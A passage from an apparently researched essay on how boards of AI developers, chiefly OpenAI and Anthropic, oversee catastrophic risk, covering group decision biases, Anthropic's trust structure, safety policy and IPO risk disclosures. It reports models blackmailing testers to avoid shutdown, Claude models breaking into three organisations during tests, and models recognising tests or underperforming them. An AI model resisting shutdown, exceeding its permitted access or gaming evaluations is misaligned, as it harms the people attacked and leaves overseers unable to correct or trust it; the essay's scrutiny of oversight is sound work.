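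OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, the directors had reason to ask whether the new designs would make their tests less reliable. OpenAI's research leaders gave the reply, and the directors do not seem to have answered in public.

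### How groups lose what one member knows

Warnings like this often reach only one or two directors, and groups are bad at using information that only one member has. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every student had read all the evidence, 83% of the groups chose the strongest candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of that candidate's strengths, although the four together had all of them. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose the strongest candidate.

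Probability explains part of this. Suppose each of five directors has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact they all know then has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of being mentioned by at least one of them, compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. People also tend to discount new facts that conflict with the preference they brought to the meeting, as Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm* (2003).

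Later studies have confirmed the basic result. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 of them in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all of it. Most participants were students with little at stake, whereas directors have more time and can ask for documents. But James Larson and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Groups* (1996), found that teams of doctors also discussed shared information earlier and more often than information only one of them had.

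This is a serious problem for boards that average their forecasts. Suppose all five directors start with a 2% estimate of the probability of danger, but two of them have each seen a different warning sign that quadruples the odds. Those two say 7.5%, the others say 2%, and the mean is 4.2%. If the warnings are independent and the two directors describe them to the others, everyone should multiply the original odds by 16 and arrive at about 25%, which is higher than any average of 2% and 7.5%.

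A board can reduce the problem by having each director write down an estimate and the main reason for it before the meeting, then revise it after reading the others' reasons without their names. Forecasters call this the Delphi method. Gene Rowe and George Wright's review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), found that it did better than ordinary discussion in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Eight studies are not many, but the method would require almost no time or money from a board.

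### Deferring to the expert or the chief executive

A director who can't judge a forecast herself may sensibly rely on a colleague who can, but people are not very good at deciding when to do this. Francesca Gino and Don Moore found in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2007) that people gave advice too little weight on easy questions and too much on hard ones. Predicting when AI will automate research is very hard, so directors may give a colleague's forecast too much weight.

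Deference also makes a board look more certain than it is. If four directors adopt the expert's 2%, the minutes will show five matching estimates that all rest on one person's judgement. OpenAI called Kolter "an invaluable technical director for our governance" when it appointed him in 2024, and for two years he was the only AI researcher among its outside directors. Now that Christiano has joined, D'Angelo and Nakasone, the other members of the SSC, can hear two experts question each other. Kolter hasn't published a forecast, so outsiders don't know whether he and Christiano disagree.

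Directors have other reasons to defer to a chief executive. The chief executive controls much of what they see, and they may not want to oppose the chief executive's plans alone. James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors for *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (2005) and found that at companies doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how many colleagues shared their doubts about the strategy. This made them less likely to speak up, and the company more likely to keep the strategy. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick found that team leaders who felt powerful talked more, and that their teams communicated less openly and performed worse.

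The SSC's members can at least discuss their doubts without Altman present, and two of them are experts. Anthropic's outside directors would have to look beyond the board for a second expert opinion on Amodei's forecasts.

### Choosing directors by their forecasts

Appointing directors who expect powerful AI soon and fear it seems to be one remedy for a board that is too relaxed. The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and Christiano plainly fits. Some evidence supports this approach. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members disagreed at the start made better decisions than groups that agreed, even when no member had initially favoured the best option.

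But if directors are chosen for their forecasts, the person appointing them can largely predict their votes. In the invented example, replacing the director whose forecast is 20% with a second one whose forecast is 0.5% would lower the mean from 5.7% to 1.8% and turn a delay into a release, even though nobody had learned anything new about the model. Whoever controls appointments could decide safety questions years in advance. Toner's complaint that Altman kept proposing people with a commercial startup background suggests that directors were already worried about this in 2023.

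Choosing directors for their alarming forecasts also tends to select for error, because the highest of a hundred estimates is likely to be high partly by mistake, just as the lowest is likely to be low partly by mistake. A director known for a forecast may also find it embarrassing to abandon it. Christiano has at least shown that he will restate his view as evidence arrives. But he thinks developers should stop improving their algorithms now, a position he admits few people share, and this could make managers think that he has decided before they present their case.

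A board can end up selected for optimism without anyone intending it. People who think a company may cause a catastrophe often refuse to work with it, and those who agree to may be criticised by their friends. Wilkins asked why anyone who believed what Christiano says would stay on OpenAI's board instead of "ripping the wires out of the walls". In the statement he published on joining, Christiano said that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". If everyone who shared his fears refused to serve on the board, only people who thought the risk was small would oversee the company.

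A nominating committee could choose candidates for their forecasting skill rather than for what they predict. It could ask them for probabilities on questions that will be settled within months, such as whether the next model will cross a given capability threshold or whether outside testers will get past its filters, and then score their answers. The committee would need dozens of questions to learn much, and a good record over six months does not guarantee good judgement about the next three years. But it could judge alarmed and relaxed candidates by the same standard, and the directors could keep scoring forecasts after the appointment.

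## Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's stockholders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) share the power to choose the company's directors. The Trust's members own no part of the company. Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation (PBC), but the law doesn't specify how much weight a PBC's directors must give to public harm. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it said it did not think PBC status was enough to handle the problems it expected from powerful AI.

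### Who elects the directors

The Trust owns one share of Class T stock. The share earns nothing and the trustees cannot sell it, but it lets them elect and remove directors. In April 2026 they appointed Narasimhan, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. The other three appointees are presumably Hastings, Kreps and Liddell, since the remaining directors were the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

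The prospectus for the November share sale also provided for a special share for the founders. Anthropic describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of directors outside Class T | None |
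| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four founders can therefore outvote all other stockholders combined on general matters, so the Amodeis need the support of two others.

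Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, explains that the Trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself. Stockholders elect another three, so in practice the founders choose them. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a September draft, counted four Trust directors, a majority only if the seventh is counted as the Trust's.

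If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was taking unacceptable risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They could replace their three directors with people who would vote him out, but a majority of the seven-seat board takes four votes, and the nominating committee could keep the seventh seat for someone who supported him. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

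Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has the formal power to elect most of its board. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and executive, on the nominating committee. She can therefore help to block the Trust's choice for the deciding seat.

### Who can overrule the Trust

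Before the prospectus came out, critics complained that Anthropic had not published the conditions under which stockholders could change the Trust. They suspected that investors could neutralise the Trust whenever investors disliked what it did. Fried and Reiter, by contrast, welcomed the stockholders' power over the trustees.

The founders now seem to matter more than outside investors do. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Anthropic's employees would apparently be able to vote, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign in 2023 to get the directors' decision reversed.

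Such a vote could protect the company from trustees who acted on bad information, which employees are well placed to recognize. But founders and employees also have a lot of money at stake. Dario Amodei's holding of about 245 million shares, which includes options and some shares he only votes on others' behalf, was worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it. If they disagreed with the trustees about whether a model was safe enough to sell, they could help decide a dispute about their own conduct.

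The founders' special vote is not permanent. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause by the other members. If fewer than three members remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

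Anthropic's founders think that AI systems may soon automate most AI research. If that happens in the next few years, the founders will presumably still be at the company, and the Trust would be at its weakest during the period it was set up for.

Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A hostile buyer would probably have to win two yearly elections to replace most of the directors stockholders elect. Anthropic has also planned for losing the Class T share. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

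### How a Risk Report reaches the board

The Risk Report is the main document that directors use to learn about catastrophic risk. Anthropic introduced it in February 2026 with version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each report describes what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what protections are in place. It must also explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

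Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets out how the company assesses risks. Its own specialists assess the risks and write a report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually also consult trusted outsiders. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two approve the report and make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next.

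The board and the Trust do not have to receive anything until this point, when the chief executive and the RSO must promptly send them the decision, the report and the internal feedback. The feedback is especially valuable because it lets directors see where Anthropic's own staff disagreed with the conclusion. In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors had to get that sort of information from an employee who stopped one of them after a meeting.

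Directors may still learn about a new model late. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date could be on sale for almost seven months before a Risk Report covers it. The company must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but the rule about sending documents to the board and the Trust mentions only Risk Reports.

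Some information can reach the board from further down the company. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and most others get a version with few redactions. Palazzolo put the total staff at around 3,000 in May. Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on all these reports, including those that management rejects. If a complaint is about the RSO, at least one of the people receiving it must be a director. This may not bypass management, because the chief executive and the president are both directors.

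### When directors can refuse approval

When a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report before the company can rely on it. Such an analysis is an argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

Suppose all developers' models together cause a 3% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and that without Claude the chance would be 2.8%. If management's main reason for releasing Claude is that it adds only 0.2 percentage points to that risk, the trustees can block the decision even if every director supports it. But if management argues that Claude's filters keep the absolute risk low, the chief executive and the RSO can approve the report alone.

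The directors and trustees therefore get a veto when management admits that the overall risk is high, but not when management mistakenly believes that it is low. The second case is at least as dangerous. The rule also gives managers a small incentive to argue that the risk is low, since doing so avoids two extra approvals. The policy leaves judgement calls, such as whether a marginal argument plays a "major role", to the RSO.

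Anthropic's directors govern the company, so a majority of them could read any Risk Report and order a delay, even if the policy doesn't provide for it. The trustees have no such general authority. Outside the marginal-risk procedure, they can advise, or replace the directors they control and wait for the new ones to act.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees a better way to check management's claims. They can ask for an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic promised them regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see almost everything and can publish their disagreements. These reviews are separate from Anthropic's later promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

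An external review is compulsory only if a model passes the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. Otherwise, a review happens only if somebody on the Trust suspects that a report needs checking. The reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so under the normal procedure management has already approved it before they see it. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier.

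### The safety and risk committee

Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan, a physician and scientist, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he should be able to tell a planned test from a convenient result found afterwards. Liddell has been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, according to Anthropic, and was deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. He probably knows a good deal about how large organisations lose track of risks.

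The committee's two members could question whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but neither is an AI researcher, and they would need help to judge whether a model had deliberately done badly on a test. With only two members, the committee also has little protection against one deferring to the other.

Version 3.4 of the safety policy gives the committee no mandate. Risk Reports go to the whole board, and the policy assigns duties to the chief executive, the RSO, the board and the Trust without mentioning the committee. Any power the committee has over a release must therefore come from another source. OpenAI's SSC, by contrast, can halt a model under an agreement that the company cannot end without California's consent.

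### The end of the pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, gave directors a fairly simple rule. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but allowed interim measures if Anthropic couldn't provide the required ones immediately.

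Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

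Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if every competitor close to that level has strong protections and its own are worse. Neither condition applies when several companies are close to that level and at least one competitor lacks strong protections. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this is not a commitment, since any company can pause.

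The argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause by Anthropic alone might only send its customers to a less careful company. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all acted on it, none would stop first. The argument also suits Anthropic's financial interests, so directors had good reason to test it, for example by asking how long a pause would have delayed the company and which competitor would have gained.

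Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. If Anthropic followed the same rule in February, the directors voted to remove the pledge after consulting the trustees, who had no veto. The Trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until Narasimhan joined in April. Outsiders cannot tell from the new policy whether any director questioned the reasoning or asked for something in return.

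The change made the directors' work harder. Under the old rule, they could ask whether the required safeguards existed. Now they have to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks and, in some cases, how Anthropic's protections compare with those of companies whose models they cannot inspect. Directors with different forecasts will find it much harder to agree on these judgments than on whether a safeguard exists.

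Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. One of the July changes shows how much a director needs to understand before approving a few lines of text. Anthropic has two tests for whether a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research. The first is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The July change revised the second test, which is whether automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress.

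Suppose that AI capabilities never rose by more than 10 points a year before AI did much of the research, and that without AI's help they would now rise by only 5 because the easy improvements are running out. If that help brings the actual rate to 12, automation has more than doubled progress. But 12 is less than twice 10, so the second condition isn't met. Anthropic says the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace is less of a warning. This is reasonable, but the compulsory external review and the remaining promises to delay both depend on the same threshold. July's change to the definition therefore also settled when those protections begin, which a director who thought it was only a clarification would have missed.

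### The break-ins disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

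The policy doesn't guarantee that directors would hear about such an incident quickly. Management must notify the board promptly if a report of noncompliance turns out to be true and involves a material safety risk. But that procedure starts with an employee who believes somebody has broken the policy, and a badly configured test may not break it. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and three break-ins are far below that level.

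When a model gets out of a test environment, the next Risk Report should mention it if Anthropic's protections did not work as an earlier report described, but that report could come months later. The Trust might learn of the incident sooner through its regular briefings, if management chose to include it. Anthropic could close this gap with a one-sentence rule requiring managers to report any such incident to the safety and risk committee within a day.

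The pauses delayed the company's work and show that it took the break-ins seriously. But managers can pause a test or a training run without asking directors, so the pauses are not evidence about the board. To pass the test of action, the directors must have ordered the pauses, set conditions for ending them, or examined management's decision and agreed with it for their own reasons. The policy also doesn't name a director or trustee to oversee incident investigations, although the managers who ran the tests should not be the only people deciding what went wrong.

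### Whether the board is too close to management

Daniela Amodei chairs the board that oversees her brother, and both are company executives. The other founders help them choose the third stockholder-elected director, and founders are likely to control the committee that must approve the seventh director. An outside director who regularly opposed management would need the Trust's support to keep her seat.

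Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley is full of "echo chambers" whose members believe their work is good for humanity, and that such people may not ask the right questions about public benefit. Independent directors are supposed to ask those questions, but a director who joins because she admires Anthropic's mission may be slow to notice when the company departs from it.

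Anthropic can reply that much of this is normal. Founders control many technology companies, and at almost every company, managers write the reports that directors read. Anthropic says most of its directors and all members of its audit and pay committees are independent. Reuters pointed out that SpaceX's share sale concentrated power in Musk, whereas Anthropic spreads it among seven people. Gadinis also thinks investors' questions after the listing could do as much to hold the company to account as its unusual structure.

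These are good answers to the charge that Anthropic is worse governed than its competitors, but weaker reasons to trust its safety claims. Nasdaq's independence standard mainly concerns a director's ties to the company, and a director can meet it without being able to question a Risk Report. Investors will ask plenty of questions, but mostly about revenue.

### A Trust without a safety researcher

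*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described the Trust as a group of "experts in AI and ethics". That description fitted the first trustees better than it fits the present ones. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC, was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024. Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, has also left. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, left as the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. He said in Anthropic's announcement that he was impressed by how well the leadership's commitment to safety had endured, but this is weak evidence because people rarely criticise a company in its own press release.

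By late September 2026 the trustees were Cuéllar, the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic described their experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics". The prospectus also promises trustees with expertise in AI safety, which is not on Anthropic's list.

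Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke's appointment supports this judgement. He has had to make major decisions based on uncertain forecasts, and he understands how a failure at one institution can spread to others. He will advise Anthropic on AI's economic effects, a sensible role for a Nobel-winning economist. But he is unlikely to know whether a test of a model's willingness to deceive its developers was sound.

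Shah has described the Trust's role as appointing directors who will balance the company's duties to stockholders and the public. On this view the Trust is a backstop, and its trustees need to recognise good directors more than they need to understand models, just as many bodies that appoint experts are not expert themselves. However, none of the four directors the Trust has chosen so far is an AI researcher, so its appointments have not made up for the trustees' own lack of expertise in AI research.

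The policy also requires the trustees, who already choose directors, to decide when a Risk Report needs an outside review, whether the proposed reviewers are competent, and whether to accept management's argument that a dangerous model adds little to the world's risk. An adviser who worked for the Trust could help with these decisions, and so could a fifth trustee. Anthropic intends the Trust to have five members but named only four when Bernanke joined. The existing trustees choose new ones and have to consult the company, but they don't need the founders' permission to pick an AI safety researcher.

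## What directors sign when a prospectus warns of catastrophe

Anthropic's directors became legally responsible for a long account of their company's dangers when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances and risks. The Securities Act of 1933 requires the company, its chief executive, its chief financial and accounting officers and a majority of its directors to sign the statement.

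### Liability under Section 11

Section 11 of the Act lets buyers of the shares sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or was misleading because it left out a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. The buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and they can sue every director, including those who did not sign.

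A director can defend herself by showing that she investigated reasonably and then believed, on reasonable grounds, that the statement was true and complete. For audited accounts, she can rely on the auditors unless she has reason to doubt them. But outside experts don't normally certify the risk factors, the part of the prospectus that lists what could go wrong. She must investigate those herself or show that it was reasonable to rely on the officers who knew the subject.

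A federal court in New York applied these rules strictly in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), a case about a builder of bowling alleys. One outside director had joined the board about a month before the offering and had relied on the executives' general assurances. The court held him liable for errors outside the audited figures. It also held that a director's liability under Section 11 does not depend on whether he read the registration statement or understood it. His signature does not show whether he understood it either.

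A director's signature may not show that the director saw the final text, because directors commonly give an executive a power of attorney to sign later amendments for them.

Damages depend on the share price. If an investor bought Anthropic's shares at the offer price of $83 and they were worth $60 when she sued, she could recover at most $23 a share, less any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause. Outside directors who did not know about the falsehood owe damages only in proportion to their blame, and the company or its insurers usually pay. Investors must sue within three years of the offering, so Section 11 gives directors little reason to investigate a danger that might take longer to appear.

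### Why companies list so many risks

Directors whose forecasts of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100 could all sign the same prospectus warning. Suppose an AI accident would expose a company to $20 billion in claims if its prospectus had not mentioned the danger, and to none if it had. A director who thinks the accident has a 1% chance of happening would expect the warning to save $200 million. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the warning would be worth including unless it reduced the proceeds by more than about 0.25%. A director who put the chance at 10% would have ten times as much reason to include it, and one who put it at 0.1% would still include it if she thought investors would hardly react.

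Anthropic's warnings evidently did not put investors off. The day before it priced its shares at $83, the company still expected $70 to $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures with financial consequences. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), which quoted him, called existential risk "hard to hedge".

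Plaintiffs may cite a risk listed in a prospectus to show that the company knew of the danger. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm. But Anthropic's leaders had discussed these dangers publicly for years, so leaving the risks out of the prospectus would have given little protection against such a lawsuit.

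The law also affects how companies word their warnings. A 1995 statute protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful cautions, but Congress excluded initial public offerings. Lawyers therefore have a reason to write that something "could" happen rather than give a date or a probability. Such a statement is hard to prove false, though it may mislead investors if the event has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, under a different securities law, over filings that described privacy failures as a possibility when the company allegedly knew one had already occurred.

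SEC staff, rather than a director, may have prompted a warning in a prospectus. They can ask a company to expand its discussion of risks, and companies often revise their filings in response, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June and amended it five times before publishing it on 26 October.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risk factors. They run to more than 70,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. A director reading 250 words a minute would need nearly five hours to read them.

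In the filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It says people have raised such concerns "both within our organization" and outside it. Models could also "resist shutdown" and blackmail people into keeping them running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

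Several of the warnings concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic says that flaws in one model could pass to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate". It also warns in the filing that progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. After each warning, Anthropic describes the possible damage to its business, because the filing is written for investors. A director judging a safety claim would also have to consider the harm to everyone else.

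On 2 November Anthropic added a more specific warning that, according to its internal estimates, it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic had revised the definition of this capability threshold in July. The company said it had not found that any current model had crossed the threshold, but was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately in the past, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

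That admission is more useful to a director than most of the 93 pages because it describes something that has already gone wrong, and the director can ask how long the company took to notice. Another useful fact, from a September draft, is that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. That week may not be typical, but a director could ask for the figures from other weeks. In the same draft, Anthropic called its models' possible awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

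The risk factors do not show how the directors weigh these dangers against one another, though a board has to decide which of them to accept. Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could outpace its safeguards, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as also claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. The filing also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

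### The filing and what Anthropic's leaders said in public

Boston 25 News reported that Amodei said in September that AI might be six to 12 months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the whole internet. Anthropic says in the filing that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The danger is much the same, but only Amodei's version is a capability forecast with a date that a director could later check. As chief executive, he also had to sign the filing. The other directors are answerable for the filing's wording, which is consistent with their sharing his forecast, rejecting it or never having discussed it.

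That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to the website The State of AI. He thought there was a more than 10% chance of this happening within the decade, and admitted that Anthropic still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligent AI. Hubinger is a researcher, not an executive, and his "we" does not commit the board. But he would have been one of the best employees for a director to question about the paragraph on existential risk.

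The blackmail warning is milder than the evidence Anthropic already had. CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* reported in November 2025 that the company's models had resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. A year later, the filing said future models might behave this way. Investors could hardly claim that Anthropic had hidden the results, since it had disclosed them itself, and blackmail in a contrived test is different from blackmail by a model in use. Anthropic was more direct about the break-ins it had disclosed in July, citing recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomy can lead to, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

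The filing and Amodei's public statements differ most on slowing down. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. On 19 November, the day trading began, Amodei promised without that condition that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

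This promise goes well beyond Anthropic's safety policy, which allows the company to pause but commits it to pausing only in narrow circumstances. The promise came a day after the company priced the shares and was not part of the registration statement, so Section 11 does not apply to it. Investors who felt misled by it would normally have to prove fraud, which requires at least recklessness. A director who wanted the promise to bind management could propose adding it to the policy.

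### Whether the filing is frank

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", and treats controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Much of the press had the opposite reaction. Hindustan Times called the prospectus one of the "wildest" of the decade, and Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, called the line about existential risk "a striking admission" for a company seeking shareholders' trust.

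The press compared Anthropic's filing with those of other companies that sell shares, and by that standard it is extraordinary. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common, but few include the end of humanity. Mowshowitz compared the filing with what he thinks is true and with how Anthropic's own people talk. His comparison is more useful for judging a board, because directors are supposed to know what insiders think. The wording about concerns "within our organization" supports him. Investors can learn from it that some people at Anthropic are worried, but not whether the directors are among them.

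### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX's 2026 prospectus gave 38 of its more than 250 pages to risk factors. That is at most 15%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's prospectus, and those pages had to cover rockets and satellites as well as xAI, which develops the Grok models. The difference does not show that Anthropic's directors understand AI risk better, because a company that has always talked about catastrophe has more public statements for its prospectus to match.

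Some of SpaceX's warnings about AI concern products it had already chosen to sell. It said that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, which give users harsher or less restrained material, carried heightened risks of explicit content, misinformation and sexual images of people who had not consented. A director can judge these risks without having a view on superintelligence. She could ask how often the image mode produces such pictures and have it switched off if the rate is unacceptable.

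Musk, as chief executive, had to sign the registration statement, along with SpaceX's finance and accounting chiefs and a majority of its directors. Directors who did not sign are equally exposed to a lawsuit under Section 11.

### What a signed risk factor proves

A signed prospectus is fairly good evidence that directors were informed of the dangers it describes. Anthropic's directors can no longer plausibly claim they didn't know that the company's models might resist shutdown or that AI might soon dramatically accelerate its research. This could matter in a lawsuit over the duty of oversight. But the signature does not show that they saw the test results behind the warnings, or that they heard about the dangers before the lawyers wrote them down.

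A director's signature on a prospectus doesn't show whether the director could judge the information in it. The court in *BarChris* held directors liable whether or not they understood what they signed, and a director who thinks extinction is nearly impossible has good reason to sign the same warning as one who expects it.

Section 11 gives directors a reason to check the statements in a prospectus, because having investigated them is a defence if investors sue. Lawyers and the banks selling the shares also question managers before an offering. What Anthropic's or SpaceX's directors checked is unknown, and would probably come out only if they had to describe their investigation under oath in such a lawsuit.

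Directors who sign a prospectus are deciding to sell shares, and disclosing a danger does not reduce it. The warning Anthropic added on 2 November would count as action by the board if a director had insisted on it, or had asked management what the company would do if it crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it was considering changes to its safety policy to keep humans in control of how it develops new models. The directors have to approve such changes, so their decision will be better evidence of how they respond to the danger than their signatures are.

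## The boards of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic, whose directors signed its prospectus, does little except build AI models. Frontier AI is one business among several at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, so their directors have to divide their time between worrying test results and matters such as advertising, office software or rocket launches. Founders can also outvote all the other shareholders at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, but not at Microsoft.

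Much of what outsiders know about oversight at these companies comes from proxy statements, which listed companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting. As with other filings, their facts are more reliable than their tone, because the directors are asking for votes.

### Alphabet's risk committee

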